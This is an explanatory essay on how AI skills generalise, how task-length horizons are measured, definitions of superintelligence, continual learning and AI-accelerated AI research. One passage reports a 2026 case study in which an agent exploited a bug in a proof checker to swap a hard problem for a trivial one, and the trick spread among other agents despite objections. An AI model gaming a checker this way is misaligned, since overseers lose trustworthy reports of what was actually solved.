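Researchers can rarely test how leaving one subject out of training affects a frontier model, but the Chinese company Moonshot AI provided something close to such a test in October 2026. It removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, while its predecessor had scored 33%, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

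Without the hacking lessons, the model kept 48 of the 57.5 points it had gained over its predecessor, or 83%. If hacking were a separate skill that it had learned only from those lessons, its score should have fallen back towards 33%. The 83% figure somewhat overstates how much of the gain remained, because percentages compress differences near the top of a test. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. Measured by the log odds of success, which corrects for this compression, the model kept about 73% of the gain.

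The comparison with the predecessor has other problems. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 but received much more reinforcement learning, run jointly across hundreds of kinds of task. The new model therefore probably retained whatever the base had learned about computer security from pretraining. The extra training could have taught it to use that knowledge better, much as in Cheng's experiments.

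Cyberattack material is also hard to define. An attacker has to read unfamiliar code, find a mistake in it and write a short program that exploits the mistake. Ordinary debugging uses nearly all of the same skills. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* lists coding among the new model's major advances, so the hacking score may have risen largely because the model became a better programmer. Some attack material may also have slipped past the filter.

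The gap between 90.5% and 81% is easier to interpret than the gap between either score and 33%, because it compares versions of the same new model. It indicates that direct practice still helped a model that was already good at related skills. The case is therefore decent evidence that programming skill transfers to hacking, but it gives no reason to expect a better programmer to become a better architect or manager. Even transfer between related skills is a problem for a developer who wants to keep a dangerous skill out of a model, since the model can partly learn it from harmless training.

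### How long a task can models finish?

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares domains by the length of the tasks a model can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time that people typically need for tasks the model completes half the time. To find it, METR times skilled people on many tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve that can be written as

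chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time the task takes people, h is the horizon and b is how sharply success falls with length. If h is eight hours and b is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. The horizon is therefore not how long the model itself works, and a model with an eight-hour horizon can't reliably do a day's work.

*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published by METR in July 2025, compared horizons across several kinds of work. The best models of the time had horizons of roughly one to three hours or more on software, mathematics and science questions. Their horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. If horizons doubled every four months, that gap would be a lag of about two years.

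Those figures describe old models, and newer ones have been harder to test. METR (2026) reported in February that most of the tasks behind its original horizons had taken people eight hours or less, so it needed longer tasks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

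MirrorCode, a newer programming test that Epoch developed with METR, lets models work alone for weeks to rebuild real programs from scratch, some with tens of thousands of lines of code. The best model scored 56% by July, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The models of 2026 were much weaker at original research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to find a new training technique as good as one that people had recently invented and the models had never seen. The agents had thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and their best effort achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement. So a model can write a very large program and still be poor at deciding what to try next, even when both jobs consist mostly of writing code.

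In other kinds of work, task length has little effect on success. The MIT FutureTech lab asked experienced workers to judge AI responses to text-based tasks from their own occupations, and collected more than 60,000 judgements. Models did a minimally sufficient job on roughly 50% to 75% of the tasks. MIT Sloan reports that success fell by only six or seven percentage points when a task was ten times longer. On METR's curve with b equal to 1, a tenfold increase in task length centred on the horizon lowers success from 76% to 24%.

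A likely reason is that a longer report doesn't give a model many more chances to make a mistake that ruins the whole report, whereas in a long programming job an agent may build on an early mistake for hours. A curve this flat also makes the horizon unreliable. If success falls by 6.5 points for each tenfold increase in length, a model that does 55% of one-hour tasks has a horizon of about six hours, and one that does 60% has a horizon of about 35 hours. A company that relied on time horizons from software could misjudge how soon AI will take over its office work, because for many text-based tasks the quality of the answer matters more than the length of the job.

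### Sutskever's two students

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He was trying to explain why they did so well on difficult tests but had less economic effect than their scores suggested. He gave the example of an agent that fixes a bug but introduces a second one, then fixes the second and brings back the first.

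Sutskever compared two students. One decides to become the best competitive programmer, practises for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and memorises the techniques. The other practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever expected the second student to have the better career, because that student's success came from something broader than practice. He argued that models resemble the first student, but that their training goes much further, since developers collect every existing contest problem and generate more. He suspected that developers choose what to train on partly based on the benchmarks they want to do well on.

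The claim is about both how much practice a model needs and how far the resulting skill extends, and it could be right about one but wrong about the other. The case on the first has weakened since 2025, at least within a single attempt, because the best models now learn the rules of ARC-AGI-3's hidden games in fewer actions than people do. But those models had enormous amounts of training before they met the games, and learning within one attempt doesn't show that they retain what they learn for the next. Epoch had models play the complex board game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly and, by July 2026, had found little evidence that they learned from experience, whereas people usually improve at a board game after a few evenings.

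The evidence on how far skills carry over is mixed, and Sutskever's analogy fits only part of it. Kimi kept most of its hacking ability without the hacking training, and reinforcement learning on mathematics can help with other subjects. The first student in his analogy would have gained nothing like that. But in the research tasks, models that program extremely well still mistake a flaw in their own experiment for a discovery, which is much the weakness he described.

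GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 seem to resemble his two students, in that they have equal exam results but perform differently at work. Fable may generalise better, or Anthropic may have given it far more practice at office tasks. In the second case, both models are like the first student but studied different subjects. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without knowing what each company trained its model on, and neither company publishes that.

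## What would make a general agent superintelligent?

A superintelligent general agent would have to outperform large groups of experts at virtually everything people do. Claude and a mathematician have proved the Riemann hypothesis, yet none of the six models Epoch tested in November met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. The main candidates for closing this gap are more training and thinking time, learning that continues after release, new methods, and coordinating many copies. AI systems that improve AI might speed up progress on all four.

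### How high is the bar?

Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence as, at minimum, a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and does so in a tenth of the time or less. With 20,000 experts, the system would have to surpass 200,000 person-years of expert work within one year.

The experts may use only the technology and textbooks of 2010. Otherwise, they could spend the ten years building a superintelligence and have it solve the problem. Nobody could stage such a contest, so the definition gives a sense of scale but can't be used as a test.

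The system also has to outperform human experts in virtually every field. AlphaGo, which became better at Go than any person, doesn't qualify because it can't do anything else. A system that matched human experts in every field without surpassing them would be somewhere between AGI and superintelligence.

The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises three forms of superintelligence that the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals can't.

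Each form suits different work. A person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once might finish only slightly sooner than one person at normal speed. For checking 10,000 contracts, ten people are as good as one fast person. Neither helps if the problem needs an idea that none of them would ever have. Bostrom thought any of the three forms could eventually produce the others. Genewein's definition is about results, so a system of any form could meet it.

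### The Legg-Hutter measure

Two of Genewein's co-authors, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, proposed a mathematical definition of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They started from dozens of informal definitions and concluded that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

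- π is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
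- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Agents that prefer simple explanations score higher under the weights. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives those four numbers for k = 1 to 4, but it gives 58 for k = 5. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler.

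Suppose there are only three environments, with programs of one, two and three bits, so their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist that scores 1 in the simplest environment and 0 in the others gets a weighted total of 0.5. A specialist in the most complex environment gets only 0.125. A generalist that scores 0.7 in all three gets 0.7 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8) = 0.61, which is higher than either, even though a specialist could beat it in any single environment.

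Chess is complex by this standard, so Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov, scores very low. Legg and Hutter argue that a trivial learning program would score higher. The program keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation, and usually repeats that action.

The small weight on complex environments is also a weakness. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but the simpler ones determine almost the whole score. In the toy case, an agent that scores 1, 1 and then 0 in the hardest environment gets 0.75 and beats the generalist. Most human jobs would need very long programs to describe, so becoming superhuman at all of them might barely raise an agent's score.

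The ranking can also change with the reference computer. If the three programs were one, three and four bits long on another computer, the weights would be 1/2, 1/8 and 1/16. The specialist would still score 0.5, but the generalist would score 0.48 and rank below it. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective" for this reason. Legg and Hutter had expected the choice between simple reference computers to matter little for highly intelligent agents. They may still be right, since the negative results include computers chosen specifically to cause problems.

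No program can calculate the score exactly, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the measure as unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. A tester could estimate the score by running the agent in environments described by randomly generated programs. Genewein and colleagues use the formula to support the idea that intelligence is a continuous scale, with superintelligence far above AGI, but they don't apply it literally.

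### AIXI, the ideal agent

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent, gets the highest possible score on this measure if both use the same reference computer. AIXI treats every computable environment as a possible explanation of what it observes. Each environment μ starts with the weight 2^(−K(μ)), and after each observation AIXI multiplies that weight by the probability μ assigned to what happened. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward across all possible futures.

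Suppose AIXI faces two buttons and has only two explanations to consider. Either the left button always gives a reward (weight 1/8), or the reward alternates between the buttons, starting with the left (weight 1/16). AIXI presses left and gets a reward. Both explanations fit this result, so the simpler one is still twice as likely, and AIXI presses left again. If it gets nothing, it discards the simpler explanation and knows to press left next. The full version of AIXI does this with infinitely many explanations. It explores only when it expects the information to lead to more reward later.

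AIXI has the best average performance across environments, but it can lose in a particular one. In an example from Legg and Hutter, a man points at twenty $10 notes in turn and hands over each one if the player says yes, but at the thirteenth he shoots the player for saying yes. Any sensible player has learned to say yes by then and gets shot, while a dim player who happens to say no survives.

AIXI is impossible to build because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity. To be sure it had found the shortest program that produces the data, a computer would have to rule out all the shorter ones. Some of those keep running, and no general method can determine whether a program will ever finish.

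For some incomputable quantities, a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, although nobody can tell when they have. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that no program can do this for AIXI, partly because one that keeps refining its estimates may switch forever between two equally good actions. They also showed that such a program does exist if the agent only has to come within a small margin of the best possible result. A series of ever better agents could therefore approach near-optimal behavior.

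This theory gives some support to the way developers train general agents. AIXI consists of a universal predictor and a planner that uses its predictions. Pretraining also produces a predictor, and reinforcement learning and harnesses add some planning. Genewein and colleagues conclude that the current approach might reach superintelligence without a fundamental theoretical obstacle, but they call the argument incomplete. It also does little to establish how much computation would be needed. Brute-force approximations of AIXI need rapidly growing amounts of computation for each equal step in intelligence.

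### More training and thinking time

The simplest proposal is to do more of what already works. Models have improved fairly predictably as they have grown and been trained on more data, and they also do better when they can reason for longer or make several attempts.

A little probability shows what extra attempts can do. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

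1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success, and a thousand almost always will. But if the chance is one in a billion, a thousand attempts have only a one-in-a-million chance. Someone also has to recognise the successful attempt, which is much harder for a business plan than for a proof. Genewein and colleagues report that performance levels off fairly quickly as today's models get more thinking time, so more thinking time alone would not turn an AGI into a superintelligence.

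Training has limits too. Sutskever pointed out in Patel's interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that the supply of pretraining data is finite. He expected a hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference, but not to transform everything. Patel's essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that reinforcement learning would need about a million times more computation to match the gain from one GPT generation to the next. Models have improved a great deal since then, and no developer's computation has grown close to a millionfold, so either the estimate was too pessimistic or better methods made up much of the difference.

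Genewein and colleagues also stress the importance of methods. Chess engines are strong because they ignore unpromising moves instead of searching every possible continuation. Built-in assumptions about what to ignore make a search feasible, but if they exclude the right answer, no amount of extra computation will find it.

### Learning that continues after release

Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience after a model's release. Patel illustrates the need for it with a conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's work included judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. The researcher replied that training a model to do that would be easy. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and a job contains hundreds of small tasks like this one. Human workers are valuable partly because nobody has to build a training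 programme for each task.

An agent could learn the laboratory's slides in two ways. The harness could save notes and add them to the model's context (its current input) the next day. Or the developer could train the model further on the biologist's corrections, which would change its weights.

| | Notes in context | Changes to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Cheap to write, but the model has to process them at every use | Expensive to make, but adds little or nothing to each use |
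| Best for | Facts and procedures that fit into words | Skills that are hard to describe, such as recognising a cell |
| Correcting a mistake | Someone can read the note and delete it | The mistake is hard to find and remove |
| Main weakness | Notes can omit what matters or become too numerous | New training can damage old skills |

Agents may be able to keep learning through notes alone, without changes to their weights. A reader commenting on Patel's essay suggested that training in sufficiently varied environments could produce agents that work out any new situation as they go, using notes as their memory. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 partly support this, since the model learned unfamiliar games without changes to its weights. But it did much worse when it could keep only the notes it wrote, and each game was far shorter than a career.

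Changing the weights risks catastrophic forgetting. If a developer trains a model only on slides, nothing in that training protects its ability to write a contract, and the same weights may serve both. The developer can mix in old examples, or add a penalty for changing weights that matter to old skills. A well-known version of this penalty gives the training loss

L = L_new + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

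where L_new is the error on the new task, θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its value before the new training, Fᵢ estimates how much the old skills depend on it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is too small, the model forgets. If it is too large, the model can't learn the new job.

Another difficulty is that work is rarely scored. Reinforcement learning usually relies on a final result, which could take months to arrive in an office. Sutskever thinks people learn faster because they have a robust value function, an internal estimate of how well things are going. Learner drivers can tell at once that they are driving badly, and chess players know they have blundered when they lose a piece. A model that could estimate its own progress as reliably could learn from a project long before it ended. But Epoch found that models tend to prefer their own output to better human work, so they may not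 yet judge their own work well enough.

Continual learning was still an open problem in late 2026. Many researchers are working on it, but Genewein and colleagues list it among the clear practical limitations of current models, and Epoch's board-game results are consistent with that. Patel had expected developers to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, but he thought human-level learning might take another five to ten years.

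Patel also sees spending as evidence. Developers buy thousands of practice environments to teach models to use browsers and spreadsheets, which would be largely pointless if models could soon learn these skills at work. A counterargument is that teaching a common skill once is more efficient than having every copy learn it separately. Patel accepts this for browsers, but not for company-specific knowledge, which he thinks most jobs require.

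### Could copies pool what they learn?

Sutskever compared superintelligence to a "superintelligent 15-year-old" who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Patel added that if copies of one model worked throughout the economy, each learning a different job, and the developer then combined what they had learned, the resulting model could do every job. He argued that this model would in effect be superintelligent, even if it never improved its own learning method. Asked whether this would cause an intelligence explosion, Sutskever said that very rapid economic growth was possible but that its speed was hard to predict.

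If 10,000 copies of a model each work for a year and their learning is combined, the resulting model has 10,000 years of experience, far more than any person could accumulate. It might also notice connections between jobs, such as a delay at a port that explains a shortage in a hospital. It is less certain that the model would outperform large teams of experts, because a hard research problem may require more than knowing every job as well as a good employee does.

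Combining the copies is the main technical obstacle. The developer can't safely average their weights, because two copies may store the same skill differently. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by w₁ × w₂, and the correct multiplier is 4. One copy learns the weights 4 and 1, and another learns 1 and 4. Both are right, but averaging their weights gives 2.5 and 2.5, which multiplies the input by 6.25.

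This problem doesn't arise if the copies stay identical and share each small update as they learn. Developers already train large models this way across many chips. But copies doing different jobs would have to exchange updates constantly, and a change that improved a copy's accounting might make another copy worse at nursing.

Patel reports a suggestion from the AI researcher Beren Millidge that the copies specialise and bring their experience back to a central "hive mind" model, which would learn from all of it in batches. The central model would then learn partly from records of the copies' actions, which can leave out the reasons for them. Suppose a copy refuses a refund because it remembers that the customer committed fraud. If the record shows only a polite request and a refusal, the central model may learn to refuse polite customers. It would also need a way to reject false lessons,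 since one copy's mistake could spread to all the others. Companies might not allow the central model to learn from their confidential work.

Pooling probably has diminishing returns as well. Patel expects the first thousand consultants to learn a lot and the next thousand much less, and he wonders whether the millionth would see anything important that the others missed. If total learning grew as the number of copies to the power 0.3, ten times as many copies would learn only about twice as much.

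The same reader argues that slow learners might still do well. Even if a model needs a thousand times more data than a person, tens of thousands of copies could collect that data together, and the group could learn a new job sooner than a person would. The reader adds that a system couldn't learn to win a war this way, because it can't send a thousand copies to fight a thousand different wars.

### New methods

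Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that current methods won't reach even AGI without additions, although OpenAI's president believes his company has already reached it. Some of these additions, such as better memory or more reliable planning, extend existing models. In the transformer, the network design behind most language models, the computation needed to compare every token with every other roughly quadruples when the input doubles in length. Designs whose computation grows only in proportion to the length could let an agent work from months of continuous records.

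More radical changes are harder to predict. Sutskever argues that a better learning method exists, based on how people learn. Our ancestors needed to see and walk for millions of years, so inherited knowledge may explain why children learn these skills quickly. But evolution can't have prepared people to write software, and they still learn it from far less data than models need. He infers that people have a better general way of learning, which a machine could in principle use too. He adds that human neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which would make people's way of learning harder to copy.

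The case for needing a new method is strongest where progress depends on new concepts. Today's models learned concepts such as calculus and gravitation from people, and may be much better at recombining concepts than at inventing them. Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, calls this possible limit the abstraction barrier. Genewein and colleagues consider a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but only on the scientific knowledge available before Newton. They think it very unlikely that this model would reason its way to general relativity without calculus or the concept of gravitation.

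Vafa's orbit experiment supports the same conclusion, since the network predicted planets' positions almost perfectly without learning the law of gravity. But the network was small and couldn't run experiments. The thought experiment also sets a very high standard, because human scientists took more than two centuries to get from Newton to Einstein. A fairer test would give the model instruments, time and many copies of itself. The Riemann hypothesis proof shows that a model and an expert can settle a question people had already posed, which is weaker evidence that a model can find new concepts.

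### Many copies working together

Even if individual models stopped improving at about human level, developers could run millions of them. Organisations achieve things that no single member could, so a large enough group of AGIs might meet Genewein's definition even if no individual model did. Drexler's proposal for AI services also relies on many parts, but they don't form a unified agent.

Groups of AIs could avoid some problems of human organisations. A chief executive can talk to only a few people a day, so large companies need layers of managers, who lose information as they pass it on. An AI chief executive could communicate with every worker directly. It could also run a thousand extra workers for an afternoon, then stop them and keep what they had learned.

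Not every job divides well. If a fraction s of the work has to happen in sequence, N copies can finish it at most

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

times as fast as one copy. When s is 10%, a thousand copies are 9.9 times as fast and a million are still less than 10 times as fast. The human experts in Genewein's contest already divide the work among tens of thousands of people, so adding AI workers would rarely cut the time to a tenth. The copies would have to think faster or have better ideas.

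Copies of one model also lack the variety of a human team. Genewein and colleagues observe that AI groups today often gain more from working in parallel than from real specialisation. It is an open question how much such a group can gain from dividing up the work.

History gives mixed evidence on whether more people produce more great work. A comment on *Superintelligence 5* points out that there are far more trained composers now than in the eighteenth century, but not a thousand Mozarts. The commenter blames poor organisation, and claims that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of at least a thousand between 1800 and 2000. A physicist replied that the easy discoveries had already been made, and described how each experiment on graphene, a one-atom-thick sheet of carbon, had to be much more difficult than the last. Well-coordinated AI groups could do far better than human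 science if poor organisation is the cause, but if the remaining problems are harder, AI groups will face them too.

Fast communication can also spread bad ideas. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study by Paglieri and colleagues, in which AI agents proved mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. As the problems got harder, one agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the others. Such a collective needs reliable ways to reject false results before it can benefit from its size.

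### What being digital adds, and which limits remain

An AI system is software, which gives it several advantages over people with the same abilities:

- **Copying.** A developer can copy a trained model exactly, including its memories, and restore a backup if something goes wrong.
- **Speed.** According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom estimated that electronic components could run ten million times faster than neurons and exchange signals about two million times faster. A whole system would gain less than this if it had to do more steps than a brain.
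- **Memory.** A model can take in several books within seconds, and developers can enlarge its working memory.
- **Shared experience.** Copies can exchange complete records of what they observed, while people have to summarise their experience in words.

Most of these advantages grow as computers improve, but being digital may also have drawbacks. The brain's analogue computation might use less energy than digital computation. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that people form deep, simple models of the world because they can communicate so little at a time, and a machine without that constraint might never need to form such models.

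Physics limits any mind. No signal travels faster than light, so a message takes at least about 0.07 seconds to reach the other side of the Earth along its surface. To a mind that thought a million times faster than a person, that delay would feel like more than 18 hours. Copies on different continents would have to work fairly independently, or the whole system would have to fit in a small space. Erasing information also uses a minimum amount of energy, and building anything takes time and materials.

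Many experiments can't go faster either. Suppose a research project takes ten years, eight of which are spent waiting for animals to age. Instant thought would reduce the total only to eight years. To finish in a tenth of the time, as Genewein's definition requires, a superintelligence would have to get by with far fewer experiments or replace them with accurate simulations. Neither is possible for every question, and small measurement errors can ruin long-range forecasts of systems like the weather. The definition requires success on "virtually all" tasks, so it allows a few such exceptions.

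Computational complexity is the remaining limit. A problem that can only be solved by trying every combination of n yes-or-no choices can take up to 2ⁿ attempts, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more choices in the same time. Even a superintelligence is very unlikely to play provably perfect chess, because that would require searching far too many positions.

But an agent doesn't need to play perfectly to beat every human player, and good approximations exist for many problems whose exact solutions are out of reach. Genewein and colleagues therefore think we can't infer much from these limits about whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or restore the climate. To rule out such an achievement, researchers would have to prove that no good approximation exists, and for many problems they can only learn how good an approximation can be by finding one and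 running it.

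## How soon could that happen, and what could hold it back?

Timing depends heavily on how much AI speeds up AI research. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models seem to have improved about twice as fast as in the year and a half before, mostly with help from AI. In October 2026, Google DeepMind looked for a speed-up in its own research and found no significant one. Forecasts of very capable general AI range from the late 2020s to about 2050, partly because forecasters use different milestones.

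### Three ways for AI to improve AI

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI helps people develop better AI, which then helps more with the next round. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help, and says it has not built one. Genewein and colleagues use the term more broadly and divide it into three kinds, each with a parallel in human history.

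Better designs correspond to genetic evolution. Suppose a model finds a change to the training code that halves the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. The developer can then train the next model as if it had twice as many chips, and that model may find the next change. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, in which a language model proposes programs and other software tests them, has already found faster ways to multiply matrices, the main operation in a neural network.

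Better data corresponds to culture. A proof, a software tool or a page of notes saves effort for every later agent that uses it. AlphaZero improved through better data while its design stayed fixed. Its network suggested moves, a search through continuations improved on the suggestions, and the network learned to imitate the improved choices. This kind of loop can be very quick because an agent can use a new note immediately, while a new design helps only after somebody has trained a model with it.

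The third kind is better division of labour. Einstein couldn't have worked out general relativity if he had needed to farm his own food, however many physics books he owned. In a group of AI agents, specialists might do a job with less computation, and the group could use the computation saved to run more agents and specialise further.

Human genes change slowly, so culture and division of labour produced most of our recent gains in capability. A developer can rewrite an AI system's code in an afternoon, so design changes may matter more for AI than genetic changes did for people.

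### Why the loop could speed up or die out

Suppose the first round of AI-assisted research raises a model's ability by 10 points on some scale, and each later round adds r times as much as the one before. If r is 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total never exceeds 10/(1 − r) = 20 points. If r is 1.2, the gains grow, and the tenth round adds about 52 points.

Two opposing effects determine r. Better AI raises r by getting more research done, but r falls as the easy discoveries are made and only harder ones remain. Genewein and colleagues warn that the difference between the two effects is hard to measure early on and can change later.

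The rounds may also get shorter. If the first doubling of ability takes a year and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. This is the literal meaning of a technological "singularity". No physical process can keep speeding up like this forever, so growth would eventually level off, giving an S-shaped curve. Nobody knows whether it would level off near today's abilities or far above them.

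Researchers also disagree about what the existing evidence means. Toner, Beers and colleagues report in *When AI Builds AI* that some observers see the growing use of AI in AI companies as the start of fully automated research, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Measuring the speed of progress could help settle this.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR sent staff to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work, which took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staffing and AI use.

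The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the earlier rate, the past year's progress would have taken almost two years.

The result depends on which models the analysis includes. With models from all developers, the ratio falls to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than others. Unreleased models make it hard to defend the view that the pace has not changed apart from one jump, at Claude Mythos. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that someone who looked only at released models could reach that view.

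METR tentatively guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, progress without that help would have been about 1.2 times the old rate (1.9 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.18). According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training computation doesn't explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year.

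Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, and better scores on those may not mean equal progress on work that requires judgement. METR's evaluators agree in a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But they think those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

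### Why Google DeepMind found no speed-up

In its safety report for *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its own AI research, although AI had automated some parts of the work. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, 2026) describes the main evidence. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate.

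Anthropic may be further along, but the causes of each company's progress may also have been judged differently. Argon scored above the earlier trend, and DeepMind attributed this to more computation and organisational investment. METR attributed most of Anthropic's faster progress to AI. A benchmark curve can't confirm either judgement. The measurements are also closer than "twice as fast" and "no speed-up" suggest, since METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis.

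Research may speed up less than coding does. Thomas Kwa of METR calculated the effect of an eightfold rise in code output if researchers had previously spent half their time coding. Under one standard economic model, in which extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work, research output rises by 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times. If every project instead needs code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding would at most double research output, because researchers could only double the time they spend on the other work.

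An eightfold rise in useful code would be impossible in the second case, so either the first model is more accurate or much of the extra code has little value. Not all of Kwa's colleagues accept his assumptions. A reader made the related point that a team could test many more product ideas and still find good ones only about as often as before.

DeepMind's position may already have changed. Its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The interview appeared on 29 November, more than a month after the safety report. However, he was explaining a faster launch schedule, and a lab can release models more often without improving them more per year. His remark is weaker evidence than a measurement, but it makes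 the October finding a poor guide to 2027.

### How fast is effective compute growing?

Better algorithms also get more out of the same computation. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines the growth in effective compute between two models as the factor by which computation would have had to increase to get the same improvement with the old algorithms. If a developer uses twice the computation, and new algorithms need only half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold.

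Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth rates. Computation per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms 3-fold. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. The table shows what happens if one of the three stops growing:

| Scenario | Hardware | Spending | Algorithms | Effective compute per year | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
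| All three continue | × 1.5 | × 2.5 | × 3 | × 11.25 | 2.9 years |
| Hardware stalls | × 1 | × 2.5 | × 3 | × 7.5 | 3.4 years |
| Spending stalls | × 1.5 | × 1 | × 3 | × 4.5 | 4.6 years |
| Algorithms stall | × 1.5 | × 2.5 | × 1 | × 3.75 | 5.2 years |

If one factor stalls, growth slows but doesn't stop. Spending is the factor most likely to stall, because growing 2.5-fold a year for ten years would multiply it by about 9,500. An industry that started out spending $100 billion a year would end up needing more than $900 trillion a year, several times the annual output of the world economy.

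Faster research could compensate for this. If AI doubled the pace of work on algorithms, each year would bring two years' worth of gains, a ninefold improvement. Even with flat spending, effective compute would then grow 13.5-fold a year, faster than when all three factors grow at their usual rates. But researchers test new algorithms on large numbers of chips, so a freeze in spending would probably slow work on algorithms too.

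More effective compute also may not bring proportional gains in ability. If every tenfold increase adds the same number of points to a test score, then elevenfold growth in compute each year raises the score by only a constant amount each year. Genewein and colleagues think ability could grow linearly, exponentially or somewhere in between.

### What could slow the loop?

Developers may run out of good new text this decade, and models trained repeatedly on their own raw output can get worse. But a model that thinks for longer, or makes many attempts and keeps the best, can produce better work than it usually does. Developers can train the next model on that work, much as AlphaZero learned from its own search. Agents also produce new data when they act in simulated environments. These methods can make up for a shortage of text only if developers can tell good results from bad ones.

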